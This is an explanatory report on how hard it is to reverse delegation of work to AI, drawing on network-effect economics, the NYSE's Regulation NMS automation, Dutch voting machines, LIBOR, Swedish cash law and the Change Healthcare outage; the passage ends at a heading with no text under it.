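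The 2001 draft of *Coordination and Lock-In* explains how individual users' switching costs become "collective switching costs" for a whole market. Earlier adopters would face costs if they switched, and later adopters want to be compatible with them, even though the newcomers have nothing of their own to give up. A lender founded this year has never employed loan officers or signed an AI contract, but it may still choose AI because its brokers and investors have chosen it.

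In the lending examples, "collective switching cost" has a broader meaning. It is the obstacle to a joint change that arises because each user's best choice depends on what the others have chosen. It can exist even when no user, old or new, has an individual switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer allow for such cases, since the expectation that everyone will keep the present arrangement can be enough to sustain it. They add that better coordination might solve such a problem without any payments, while small subsidies often do not help.

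Two images from a 1986 paper by Farrell and Saloner illustrate two forms of inertia. Horses tied together stay where they are because none can wander off unless the others come too. Penguins at the edge of the ice all want fish, but each waits because the first to dive runs the greatest risk of meeting a predator. The 100 lenders can have both problems. A lender may stay with AI because it expects no one else to move, or because it expects the others to move eventually and would rather not bear the burden of going first.

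Farrell and Klemperer show that a group that can coordinate its members may abandon an existing network too readily because it ignores the harm to those left behind. In the coordination example, a joint return could do more harm than good if some lenders were unable to take part. Suppose that 33 of the 100 lenders have lost their records and cannot return. The other 67 gain only 0.02 each by returning together, while the earnings of the 33 fall from 10 to 7.32 each. The group's total drops from 1,000 to about 913.

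Chen (2011), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, finds that higher switching costs for each user do not always tie the market more tightly to its leading product. The model has two sellers whose products have network effects. Products wear out at random, and customers who replace one pay a switching cost k if they choose the other seller. Chen solved the model numerically and measured concentration with an index that is 0.5 when the two sellers share the market equally and 1 when one has all of it.

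With strong network effects and no alternative to the two products, the concentration index rose from 0.645 to 0.664 as the switching cost, k, went from 0 to 1, then fell to 0.544 at a k of 1.8. When switching costs are low but not zero, a lead lasts longer than it would if customers could leave freely, so the larger seller keeps its prices down to protect it. When switching costs are high, the larger seller does better by charging its locked-in customers more, which lets the smaller one catch up. When customers had an acceptable alternative to both products, concentration rose with k throughout.

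The results concern competition between sellers, so they apply more directly to changing AI supplier than to returning to human work. Human work would correspond to the option outside the two networks. Chen assumes that customers can move to this option without a switching cost and that it has no network effect of its own. Under these assumptions, higher costs of switching between AI suppliers would make firms more likely to use people. The model cannot show how hard it would be to return to human work once its value depended on how many others used it. It does show that the switching costs of a market's members are not enough to predict how the market will behave, because the same increase in those costs can have opposite effects under different conditions.

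### The same dependence slows the first adoption of AI

Complementarity also makes it harder to delegate to AI in the first place. In the coordination example, a lender's payoff falls from 12 to 6 if it adopts AI while people run all the others. Inventors had devised the fax machine by 1843, but incompatible systems held back its use until manufacturers agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s, according to a history that Farrell and Klemperer cite. Anyone who argues that complementarity would prevent a return from AI therefore has to explain why it did not prevent the move to AI.

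One possible explanation is that AI was good enough to overcome the obstacle. In the example, it would have to earn a lone adopter more than 6 above the original figure. If that improvement lasted and applied to every AI-run firm, each would earn more than 16 when AI ran all of them, compared with 12 under people, so on profits alone the lenders would have no reason to regret the change. If a coordination problem left them worse off, something else must have started the change, such as a subsidy that later ended, a large firm that moved first, or a widespread belief that AI was about to take over. If firms differ, a minority that gains from AI even when the others don't adopt it can also start the process.

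The externality can leave firms worse off without such a push. The first lender to adopt AI goes from 12 to 14, the others follow for the same reason, and all of them end up with 8. If similar firms adopted AI one by one without subsidies and became worse off, an externality is the more likely cause. The exception is a sector where the dependence developed only after adoption. Lenders there may have been free to choose either method until brokers, investors and supervisors rebuilt their procedures around AI.

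## How do competitors, suppliers and regulators hold one another to AI-run standards?

An organisation that returns work to people still has to deal with others that have not. The third premise of the argument is that these others have settled on AI-run standards, which a firm can meet in practice only by leaving the work with AI. Competitors may set the pace, trading partners may require a format, and authorities may set a legal expectation. Much of the case that such standards exist for AI is still prediction, but there are documented examples from earlier automation. The fullest is from the American stock market, where in 2005 regulators limited a legal protection to prices that a machine could trade on without waiting for a person.

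### Competitors set the pace

If the bank in the lending example goes back to using loan officers, it loses applicants who will not wait a week and some of those who apply at night. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people on 40-hour contracts, even without allowing for holidays and illness. An AI system costs about the same per answer at night as during the day.

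Price matters more for small transactions than for large ones. Suppose an officer's decision costs $300 and a machine's costs $10, and that rivals pass the saving on to borrowers. On a $50,000 loan, the $290 difference is about 0.6% of the loan, which a borrower might accept to deal with a person. On a $2,000 loan it is 14.5%, and the bank would probably have to leave that market or delegate again.

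Share trading is one of two older cases in which customers moved to the faster supplier. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) cites research showing that a trading venue receives more orders when its reported speed improves. Delay leaves traders unsure whether they will trade and at what price. Delay also makes it harder to split up a large order, or to buy one share and sell another at the same moment.

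The other case comes from Norwegian health care in the 1990s. *Social shaping of information infrastructure* (Monteiro and Hanseth, 1995) describes how a private laboratory, Dr. Fürst's Medisinske Laboratorium, began sending test results to doctors electronically. Each doctor received about 20 reports a day and otherwise had to enter them by hand. The laboratory gave the system away, paid for the doctors' modems, and won many new customers. The county authorities, which owned most of the other laboratories and also had to pay for tests at the private one, soon saw a need to respond, and most introduced similar systems.

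In both cases, the faster service saved customers money or clerical work. A small business applying for a loan may care less about speed, so these cases do not show that AI-run firms will generally draw customers away from human-run ones. The IBM survey is evidence that many chief executives fear falling behind, but not that customers penalise firms that do fall behind. Klarna even treats human contact as a selling point.

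### Trading partners set the format

A bank that cannot read a broker's files may lose every applicant that broker would have sent, a greater loss than the few applicants it would lose by being slow. Retailers earlier put similar pressure on suppliers through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders and invoices in a fixed layout. Many large retailers made EDI a condition of supply, so a supplier that preferred paper risked losing the whole account.

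A format can also determine how people work. When a Norwegian project designed an electronic prescription, the pharmacies asked it to include the six-digit number that identified each drug in their stock systems. Nobody objected, but the doctors did not use these numbers and had no access to them. The project then needed to add the drug list to the doctors' software, and this depended on a supplier that was not taking part. Monteiro and Hanseth point out that a single field in a message had tied together the routines of several organisations.

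They call such an arrangement irreversible, a term they take from the sociologist Michel Callon, to the extent that people can no longer return to the point where it was one option among several, and that it shapes what they choose next. They expect shared formats to become more irreversible as the installed base grows, meaning the stock of systems that already use them. If a new version is compatible with the old one, each user can switch independently, but compatibility limits how much the designers can change. For an incompatible version, Monteiro and Hanseth see three ways forward:

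- All users change over on the same "flag day", which is harder to coordinate the more users there are.
- Someone builds gateways that translate between the old format and the new one.
- A separate network grows up beside the old one, although few people will want to join while it has few users.

They give the internet as an example of a system approaching irreversibility, where even a modest revision of one basic protocol required changes to 58 other standards. Irreversibility had not yet become a problem in the Norwegian health network, so they were only forecasting it there.

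AI agents, which carry out tasks such as ordering goods, now have their own protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI systems to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents, and its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent show that its user authorised a purchase. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a protocol for communication between agents is useful only if both sides use it. A supplier that doesn't support such a protocol could therefore lose orders from buyers who have come to rely on it.

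Chan and colleagues also discuss "agent channels", which separate AI agents' interactions with an online service from everyone else's. A service could offer agents a simpler interface, faster responses and a higher request limit. It could also keep the limit low on its human channel to encourage agents to use their own. People could still use the service, but on worse terms than agents.

How easily a person can step in depends on the design. A2A uses HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, so a business could build a page that shows its staff what an agent receives. But in a scheme that Chan and colleagues describe, agents can agree in ordinary language on a compact data format and then exchange messages only in that format. A loan officer who took over halfway through would need software to read the exchange.

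A person can take over from an AI agent more easily when the agent works inside an account the person already has. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should control this kind of use. In the arrangement it defines, the agent has no powers that the user lacks, and the user can withdraw its authority at any time. To reverse the delegation, the user only has to log in and do the work. Where the platform has control, it can also set a human standard by forbidding agents and requiring people to operate their accounts themselves.

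The protocols exist, but the penalty for not using them is mainly a prediction. Chan and colleagues described agents that still used ordinary software interfaces and had difficulty with websites designed for people. The share of buyers who will order only through a protocol would be a better measure of dependence on it than the number of companies that support it, since a company can support a protocol and still take orders by telephone.

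### Regulators, courts and insurers set legal expectations

Reporting rules can make automation necessary without mentioning it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required exchanges to create a consolidated audit trail of share trading. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), investors made 22.1 million trades a day in 2009 in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange alone, or about 940 a second over a trading day of six and a half hours. An exchange that went back to paper records could not comply at that volume.

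Courts can create a similar expectation through the law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

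In a later case Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an AI collision warning costs a ship $5,000 a year and prevents a $20 million accident with a probability of one in a thousand. P × L is then $20,000, and a shipowner who sails without the system is negligent by this test.

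That shipowner has a duty to use AI alongside the crew but can still leave the crew in command. The test would favour handing command to the AI only if the crew's interventions did more harm than good and a court accepted the evidence for this. In that case, a company that returned navigation to people would face claims for damages that its AI-run rivals avoided.

Returning to human work together would not necessarily remove this legal risk. American courts usually judge doctors by accepted professional practice, so if doctors moved away from AI together, the standard of care could change too. But under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, following common practice is no defence. If every shipping company went back to human lookouts, the warning system would still be available and cheap, and each company could still be liable for leaving it out. A legislature might have to change the law before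 the companies could return without that risk. It is still a prediction that courts would apply this old doctrine to a failure to use AI.

Insurers can turn expectations about AI use into terms of cover. Many cyber insurers ask customers to protect their accounts with a second login step, and an insurer could similarly charge more for ships that lack AI warning systems. At present, however, insurance also discourages AI use to some extent. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions from January 2026 that let insurers refuse claims arising from the use of generative AI.

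### Regulation NMS and the trading floor

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most trading in the shares listed there. In its traditional auction, a "specialist" executed each trade by hand, so the specialist and the floor brokers had a chance to take part. Competing venues matched orders by computer. In January 2005, a small order that could trade immediately took an average of 10.1 seconds at the NYSE.

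The order-protection rule in the SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) changed the legal position of trading floors by protecting only automated prices. It required trading venues to have procedures to prevent "trade-throughs", trades at a worse price than a protected price displayed by another venue. For its price to qualify, a venue had to let an incoming order trade at once against the displayed price, report the result and update the price, with no human discretion after the order arrived.

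Suppose the floor offered a share at $20.00 and a computerised venue offered it at $20.01. If both prices were automated, the computerised venue could not normally sell at $20.01 while the better price was available, but it could if the floor's price was manual. A buyer of 100 shares could still try the floor and save a dollar, but would have to wait for an answer.

Manual trading therefore remained legal, but others could bypass an order left on a manual floor and trade at a worse price. In arguing for protecting automated prices, the SEC warned that traders place fewer orders when others frequently bypass them, and that fewer orders make a market less useful to everyone. By the same reasoning, a floor without protection would tend to lose orders, and would lose more as it became less useful.

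An older rule also covered manual prices, so fast venues had to take account of slow ones. The SEC first proposed to keep a weaker version, under which automated venues could ignore a manual price only if the difference between the prices was within a set limit. Nearly all commenters wanted protection for automated prices alone. The SEC agreed, because waiting for manual responses could delay investors' orders too much.

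Commenters also disagreed about how fast an automated venue had to respond. Some wanted a limit of between 250 milliseconds and one second, while others feared that venues would have no reason to beat a fixed limit. The SEC required an "immediate" response without setting a numerical limit. It said that, under industry conditions at the time, other venues could bypass a venue that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Because that one-second threshold depended on industry conditions, it could shrink as the industry became faster. By 2008, high-frequency traders were completing trades in three to seven milliseconds, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

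The NYSE responded with its Hybrid Market, introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. The new system raised the limit on automatic trades from 1,099 shares to one million and made automatic execution the default for orders that could trade immediately. Labovitz, a project insider, says the work took more than two years and compares it to changing the rims on a moving car.

Floor trading had been shrinking long before this. Its share of NYSE volume fell from 70% in 1990–91 to about half in 1999. A noticeable further decline began in 2002, around the time the exchange started showing waiting orders to traders off the floor. The share was just over 20% by June 2006 and below 10% by mid-2007.

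The exchange as a whole also lost ground. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Its volume fell much less, from about 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion (estimated by applying each percentage to that year's average daily volume), because total trading in those stocks rose from 2.1 billion shares a day to 5.9 billion. Staying manual can't fully explain the loss, since the exchange's share settled near 25% after it had automated. The rule protected the best automated price on any exchange, however small, which helped new competitors. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) counts 17 exchanges trading listed shares, compared with eight in 2005.

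It is uncertain how much of the automation the rule caused. The SEC called the rule an important impetus. The NYSE gave three reasons for the Hybrid Market: compliance with the rule, customers' wish to choose between speed and the auction, and growing trading volume. Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president at the time, later said that the exchange would have had to automate anyway because specialists could not handle the volume. The rule probably sped up a change already under way. It also made holding out less attractive by removing protection from any exchange that did not automate.

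The standard took hold even though floor traders were useful. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that the Hybrid Market made trading more expensive but prices more efficient. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) reports that when COVID-19 closed the floor in March 2020, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew, compared with similar shares that the closure did not affect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* describes the research on the closure as mixed overall. Yet the exchange lost little market share while the floor was shut, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* The closure was short, but this suggests that an exchange may gain little business from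 the benefits of floor traders, and so has little commercial reason to employ more of them.

In June 2026 the SEC voted unanimously to propose abolishing the rule (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). An SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). One of the SEC's arguments is that markets are now so automated and closely connected that they no longer need the rule.

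Abolishing the rule would end the legal disadvantage of manual prices, but it would not slow the competing venues or bring back the floor brokers, whose number fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred over several decades. If the floor fails to recover, that would fit hysteresis. It would fit Kinney's account equally well, because if the exchange would have automated without the rule, removing it should make little difference.

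### How the standards reinforce one another

In the stock market, each group gave the others reasons to keep to the standard. Fast venues came first, and their speed influenced what commenters asked for and what delay the SEC considered unreasonable. The SEC's rule then put the NYSE at a disadvantage if it stayed slow. Brokers' software could already tell whether an individual price was manual, so customers could act on that automatically.

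Regulation also affected what the venues competed on. A separate SEC rule made them publish order-execution statistics, including speed, and orders tended to go to venues whose published speed improved. In 2025 some commenters told the SEC that the order-protection rule had narrowed competition between exchanges to factors such as speed and fees.

Lending could develop in the same way. Suppose brokers' software sends applications only to lenders that answer within an hour, and investors buy only loans with a machine-made risk score. A bank that returned to loan officers would need both groups to make an exception. If only the investors did, the bank would get no applications from brokers. If only the brokers did, it could make loans but not sell them. Because neither exception would help the bank without the other, each group could truthfully say that it had little reason to change while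 the other stayed as it was.

But the groups do not always push in the same direction. An insurer that excludes AI-related claims from its coverage gives a bank a reason to keep its loan officers, even if brokers prefer machines. Unusually, the stock market's regulator wrote the difference between human and automated work into the rule itself.

### Adapters and laws that require people

Adapters, which let incompatible systems work together, are the main technical answer to this argument. Monteiro and Hanseth describe one kind, the gateway. A small supplier can often satisfy a retailer's EDI requirement by filling in a web form or paying a service to convert its documents. Similarly, an AI system could turn a broker's data file into a readable summary for a loan officer and convert the officer's answer back into the broker's format. The bank would still delegate the conversion to AI, but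 a person would decide the loan.

Adapters can translate between formats, but they don't help with deadlines if the broker's software waits one hour and the officer needs a week. Before relying on adapters, a bank would need to know whether its partners require a particular format or a particular response time.

The Hybrid Market shows how far an adapter can help with speed. It let floor brokers and specialists place hidden orders electronically in advance, and let specialists use algorithms to respond to incoming orders. People still exercised their judgement, but they did so before an order arrived, and software then completed the trade. Beunza and Millo (2015) argue in *Blended Automation* that this design preserved the market's social structure, and that the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, suggests this made the market more resilient.

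Specialists at the exchange also kept running the opening and closing auctions by hand, and trading switched from automatic execution to the auction when a price moved too quickly. Immediately after the exchange introduced the Hybrid Market, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time. During the remaining 1.1%, people briefly took back the work, but the exchange's prices were then manual, so other venues could trade past them.

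More capable AI may make adapters less necessary. Chan and colleagues expected that agents could soon learn to use interfaces designed for people. If customers send such agents to a shop's ordinary website, the shop has less reason to build a separate channel for them or to close the website. Better AI could therefore weaken format standards, even as it raises the speed expected of firms.

Separate channels for AI agents and humans can also help people reverse delegation to AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could shut its agent channel and leave the human one open if malicious instructions were spreading between agents. The service would keep running only if enough people could still do the work.

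Some laws counter AI-run standards by requiring human involvement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The regulation protects only individuals, so it would cover a sole trader seeking a loan but not a company. A California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed clinician, rather than an AI system, to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

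Rules like these also bind competitors, so a firm that employs people to comply does not fall behind. They also give every firm a reason to keep some people who understand the work. How much human capacity the rules preserve depends on what those people have to do. A bank could meet a requirement for human review with two officers who look at disputed cases, but it would need forty to go back to having people decide every loan. The two officers might also lose the ability to judge an ordinary application if they only saw applications the machine had already decided.

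## What happened when whole systems tried to go back?

A government that can require every competitor to keep people involved can also order everyone to stop using a machine. The Netherlands did this with electronic voting and has voted on paper since 2009. Since July 2026, Swedish law has required some shops to accept cash. Two other cases involved no planned return but show what ties a group to a shared system. Financial firms took years to leave the LIBOR interest-rate benchmark, and in 2024 American hospitals suddenly lost the services of the company that transmitted many of their insurance claims.

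### Voting machines in the Netherlands

Dutch law allowed voting machines from 1965. According to the Commissie Besluitvorming Stemmachines, a later official inquiry, the interior ministry neither promoted nor discouraged them for about twenty years, and each municipality decided whether to use them. The government began actively promoting electronic models in 1994 (Jacobs and Pieters, *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*). International election observers reported that by 2006 these models had reached municipalities with about 98% of the electorate (OSCE/ODIHR, *The Netherlands Parliamentary Elections 22 November 2006*). The most common machine, made by the Dutch company Nedap, kept no paper record, so nobody could check its count independently.

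In 2006 a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" obtained Nedap machines and took them apart. The group showed on national television that October, seven weeks before a parliamentary election, that an attacker could make a machine miscount by swapping its program chips. It also showed that someone nearby could pick up radio signals from the display, which threatened the secrecy of the vote. The intelligence service then found that signals from machines sold by another company, Sdu, revealed much more. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10% of voters.

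OSCE/ODIHR's *The Netherlands Early Parliamentary Elections 9 June 2010* (2010) reports that 22 municipalities went back to paper for the 2006 election, while ten others only changed supplier, moving to Nedap machines. The 22 reversed within weeks, even though most of the country went on using machines. Each municipality submits a list of totals, which officials can add up whether people or machines produced it. One municipality's choice of method therefore depended little on the others', and it could return to paper without waiting for enough of them to do the same.

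The national decision took longer. In September 2007 a second inquiry, by the Election Process Advisory Commission, published *Voting with confidence*. The commission, which included Jacobs, wanted every municipality to use the same voting method. It preferred paper because voters can understand and check it, but hand counting had caused problems, so it recommended separate machines to print and count the ballots. Within a month, a court withdrew approval of the Nedap machines, and the government withdrew the regulation that allowed it to approve any voting machines.

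Engineers built a prototype ballot printer with a metal shield against radio leaks, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of these printers one by one looked too complicated. On 16 May 2008 the government chose paper ballots and red pencils. It also proposed letting polling staff enter the paper votes into a machine for counting, but parliament rejected this. The first election entirely on paper was the European Parliament election of 2009, less than three years after the television programme.

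Only part of the cost is known. A Nedap machine cost about €5,000 and the country had some 9,000 polling stations, so replacing one machine at each would have cost about €45 million. That figure roughly indicates the value of the equipment the municipalities gave up, though much of it was old. They avoided buying the recommended printers and counters, whose hardware the commission had estimated would cost €60.9 million, excluding radio shielding and software.

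Returning to hand counting adds labour at every election. *MKBA Elektronisch stemmen tellen* (Van Doorn, Dümmer and colleagues, 2025), a cost-benefit study for the interior ministry, reports an estimate from Amsterdam that four people can count about 650 votes in an hour and forty minutes. At that rate, an average polling station in a parliamentary election, with 1,098 votes, needs about 11 person-hours. The 9.4 million valid votes of the 2010 election would have needed nearly 100,000 person-hours, about as much as 60 full-time employees work in a year. This is modest for a whole country, and polling stations can spread the work over thousands of people.

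The 2009 election went fairly smoothly, although some officials had feared chaos. Fifteen municipalities held recounts after local elections in March 2010, mostly for reasons other than the return to paper. That June the observers saw small counting problems, which they attributed to the very large ballot paper, uneven training and staff unfamiliar with hand counting. Some of the old skill had therefore disappeared, but polling staff could relearn it quickly. Most municipal officials the observers met still disliked the change, mainly because of the long hours.

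The return to hand counting has lasted, although the system is under strain. In 2023 some municipalities had to suspend a count because the counters were exhausted, and some struggle to find enough volunteers. But a national recruitment campaign that year left some municipalities with waiting lists of volunteers. Van Doorn and colleagues estimate that putting a counting machine in every polling station would cost €202 million over eight years and save only €17 million. They advise the government not to adopt such machines for now.

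The government wants to make hand counting easier instead. Rijksoverheid's *Wetsvoorstel nieuw stembiljet in consultatie* (2026) announces a bill for a smaller ballot paper, which all voters would use from 2029. The present ballot is too large for a scanner, so the new one would also remove an obstacle to machine counting. The change may therefore help sustain the return to hand counting while also making it easier to switch to machines later.

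### Leaving LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark for the interest that banks charged one another on unsecured loans. Other contracts used it to set their payments, so a company might borrow at LIBOR plus 2%. LIBOR was based on few actual transactions, and investigators found that banks had manipulated it. Its replacement for dollar contracts was SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing overnight against US Treasury securities. The change did not restore an older standard or hand work back to people, but it shows how hard it can be to leave a standard that many parties share.

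Lenders, borrowers and investors all had to move away from LIBOR. In a new contract, a firm could use another rate if the other side agreed. Existing contracts were harder to change because one side would often lose money. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at LIBOR plus a fixed margin, and the new rate is 0.1 percentage points lower than LIBOR. Switching without adjusting the margin would cost the lender $100,000 a year, so the lender would refuse or ask for compensation.

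The Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of private firms convened by the Federal Reserve, coordinated the switch from LIBOR in the United States and chose SOFR in 2017. In July of that year Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, started the worldwide move away from LIBOR, as Stromfeld recounts in *Libor transition*. Yet the value of contracts using dollar LIBOR grew from $199 trillion in 2016 to $223 trillion by early 2021. ARRC (2021) noted that this growth came despite official warnings that the benchmark would end.

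The increase is consistent with a coordination problem, in which each firm keeps using the rate that its partners use. But most of the growth came from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another price or rate. Firms may have been trading more of them, so the increase does not prove that there was a coordination problem. Still, four years of warnings and an available replacement had not been enough to reduce the total.

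Deadlines had more effect. Some dollar LIBOR rates were due to end in 2021 and the rest on 30 June 2023, which gave many old contracts time to expire. ARRC estimated that 67% of the total would expire by the later date, leaving 33%. ABA Banking Journal's *ARRC* (2021) reports that $90 trillion would remain, which is 40% of the total. On either figure, contracts covering more than $70 trillion would still be in force when the benchmark ended.

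Many of these contracts had no terms for replacing LIBOR. Tom Wipf, ARRC's chairman, warned that they could "clog court systems for years", according to ABA Banking Journal (2021). ARRC asked for legislation in New York, whose law governed many of the contracts, and also supported a federal law. Congress passed one in 2022 that applied to all contracts under American law, so the other states did not need to act separately (Beukelman, *ARRC Welcomes Passage of Federal LIBOR Transition Legislation in Omnibus Spending Package*, 2022). For sterling contracts, British regulators allowed a temporary "synthetic" LIBOR. Treliant's *The USD LIBOR Countdown Keeps Ticking* (2022) reports their estimate that less than 2% of the old sterling contracts remained.

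The move took six years from Bailey's announcement to the end of dollar LIBOR, and ARRC declared it a success in November 2023. *Post-Libor Transition, There Remain Refinements to Be Made* (Hintze, 2024) quotes a description of it as a "decade-long transition effort". The trillions of dollars measure the contracts affected and exclude what firms paid for lawyers, negotiations and new systems to change them. The change has held, partly because LIBOR is no longer published and firms can't base new contracts on it.

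### Cash in Sweden

Cash is legal tender in Sweden, but freedom of contract generally lets shops refuse it, according to *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* from the Riksbank, the country's central bank. By March 2026, very few shops and restaurants accepted cash and most bank branches no longer handled it, according to RTÉ's *Cash returns to Sweden in case of emergency*.

Going back to cash is therefore easy for one person but hard for a whole society. Someone who starts carrying notes again may still be unable to buy lunch with them. A shop that wants to accept notes needs somewhere to deposit its takings and get change. Banks have less reason to provide those services when few shops use them, and customers have less reason to carry notes when few shops accept them.

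The Riksbank wants cash to remain usable for people who cannot pay digitally and for emergencies. Its governor, Erik Thedéen, argues in FStech's *Sweden’s central bank backs cash obligation for sale of essential goods* that people should always be able to pay for food, healthcare and medicines in cash as well as digitally. In March 2026 the bank advised households to keep 1,000 kronor in cash for each adult in case of disruption, crisis or war, according to its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026). This cash will help only if shops accept it.

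A government inquiry had proposed making sellers of essential goods accept cash. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025*, the proposal also covered public charges such as healthcare and passport fees, but exempted smaller companies and applied only to staffed outlets between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. The law that took effect on 1 July 2026 covers less. Food shops and pharmacies must accept cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. Parliament asked the government to look into adding certain public services.

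The law also requires banks to offer consumers enough places to deposit cash throughout the country, and it provides for businesses to have services for change and daily takings. This makes it more likely to work than an appeal to customers or shops alone, because each group's willingness to use cash depends on the others'.

Restaurants and most other shops may still refuse cash. The duty to accept it applies to staffed checkouts, so a food shop might also avoid it by having only self-service tills. In its *Payments Report 2026* (2026), the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, calls the proposed law an important step but says cash needs further support. One weakness is access to notes. The Riksbank reports that in December 2025 one supermarket chain, ICA, made up just under 41% of the withdrawal points that banks count towards their legal duty to provide cash withdrawals, and only customers of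 two banks could withdraw money there.

Sweden is trying to keep cash available as an alternative, not to make it the normal way to pay again. The law took effect about sixteen months after the Riksbank described the inquiry's plan. It has been in force for only five months, too short a time to show whether it will work. Its total cost will depend on what shops and banks spend on handling notes that few people may use until there is an emergency.

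### The Change Healthcare outage

Change Healthcare is an American clearinghouse, a company that passes claims for payment from hospitals and doctors to insurers. It handled 15 billion healthcare transactions a year, including pharmacy orders and checks on patients' insurance. On 21 February 2024 criminals encrypted much of its system, and the company took dozens of services offline. Hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers had to find other ways to exchange information, with no time to prepare.

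The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finance* (2024) presents a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals from 9 to 12 March. Of these hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. More than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect at $1 million a day or more. A hospital losing $1 million a day would have been $20 million short by 12 March, although it might recover much of the money later.

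Most hospitals found workarounds, but few of these worked well. Ohio Society of CPAs' *AHA* (2024) reports that 81% called their workarounds "only somewhat successful" and 11% called them unsuccessful. Two-thirds said that switching to another clearinghouse was difficult or very difficult. These figures could overstate the damage, because the association represents hospitals and was asking for government help, and badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to answer.

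Doctors described similar problems. In a survey by the American Medical Association (2024), 78% had lost revenue from claims they could not submit. One respondent said they could not send paper claims to insurers that required electronic billing. In a second survey by the association, 25% said that changing clearinghouse was too expensive, and 36% cited incompatible systems or exclusive contracts. Another respondent said that most insurers kept their usual rules for paper claims, began processing them only after four weeks and rejected any with an error.

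These surveys count hospitals and practices, so they cannot show what share of claims got through. They do show that the disruption lasted for months. Many hospitals had still not returned to full operation two months after the attack, according to *Hospitals still affected by Change hack, AHA says* (Becker's Hospital Review). Six in ten hospitals had expected to need two weeks to three months to recover even after Change's systems came back.

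Nobody managed the fallback as a whole. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, the federal health department advanced providers $2.5 billion, which they would have to settle later, and pressed insurers to offer advances too. The money helped hospitals keep operating but did not restore claims processing. The American Hospital Association later wrote that how badly a hospital suffered depended partly on its cash reserves and on whether it already had another supplier.

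Few if any providers wanted to stay on paper, so the outage is weak evidence about whether a deliberate return would last. Many workarounds also used another electronic supplier rather than human work. But the outage shows why a fallback that one office could manage may fail when thousands need it at once. A clinic can fill in a paper form, but it gets paid only if the insurer accepts the form and has people to process it.

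### When one authority can decide for everyone

| Case | What one member could do alone | Who could move the others |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | Return to paper within weeks | The national government |
| LIBOR | Use another rate if the other party agreed | Regulators and legislators in several jurisdictions |
| Swedish cash | Carry notes, but not make shops accept them | Parliament, which bound some shops and the banks |
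| Change Healthcare | Send paper or find another supplier, with mixed results | Mainly the insurers, which set their own claims rules |

The Dutch case suggests that a whole system is not always harder to reverse than its members. A municipality that gave up its machines by choice would have published its results later than its neighbours and had to justify the extra work to its staff. After the national decision, every municipality had to count by hand, so the government did not need each one to want the change or to trust that the others would follow.

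Dutch law also made the decision easy to carry out. The Elections Act still set out in detail how to vote on paper, while the machines depended on a decree and ministerial rules. The government could withdraw the rules for machines and still have a complete set for paper. A banking supervisor that had rewritten all its rules around automatic logs would first have to write new ones for human loan officers. An authority can also use its power to favour automation, as the SEC did with Regulation NMS.

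A government may need outside pressure to reverse a system, even when it is able to do so. According to Jacobs and Pieters, the Dutch government had ignored earlier signs of trouble with its voting machines. It acted after a small group of campaigners demonstrated the flaws on television and threatened legal action. Without that pressure, the country could still have returned to paper but might have gone on using the machines for years.

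In the other three cases, no single decision was enough. Ending LIBOR required a replacement rate, a deadline and laws to rewrite old contracts, and it still took firms years. Sweden's parliament could have required more businesses to accept cash, but it chose to cover only sellers of some essential goods. During the American outage, the government could advance money quickly, but it could not provide staff or alternative connections in the same week.

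### What carries over to AI

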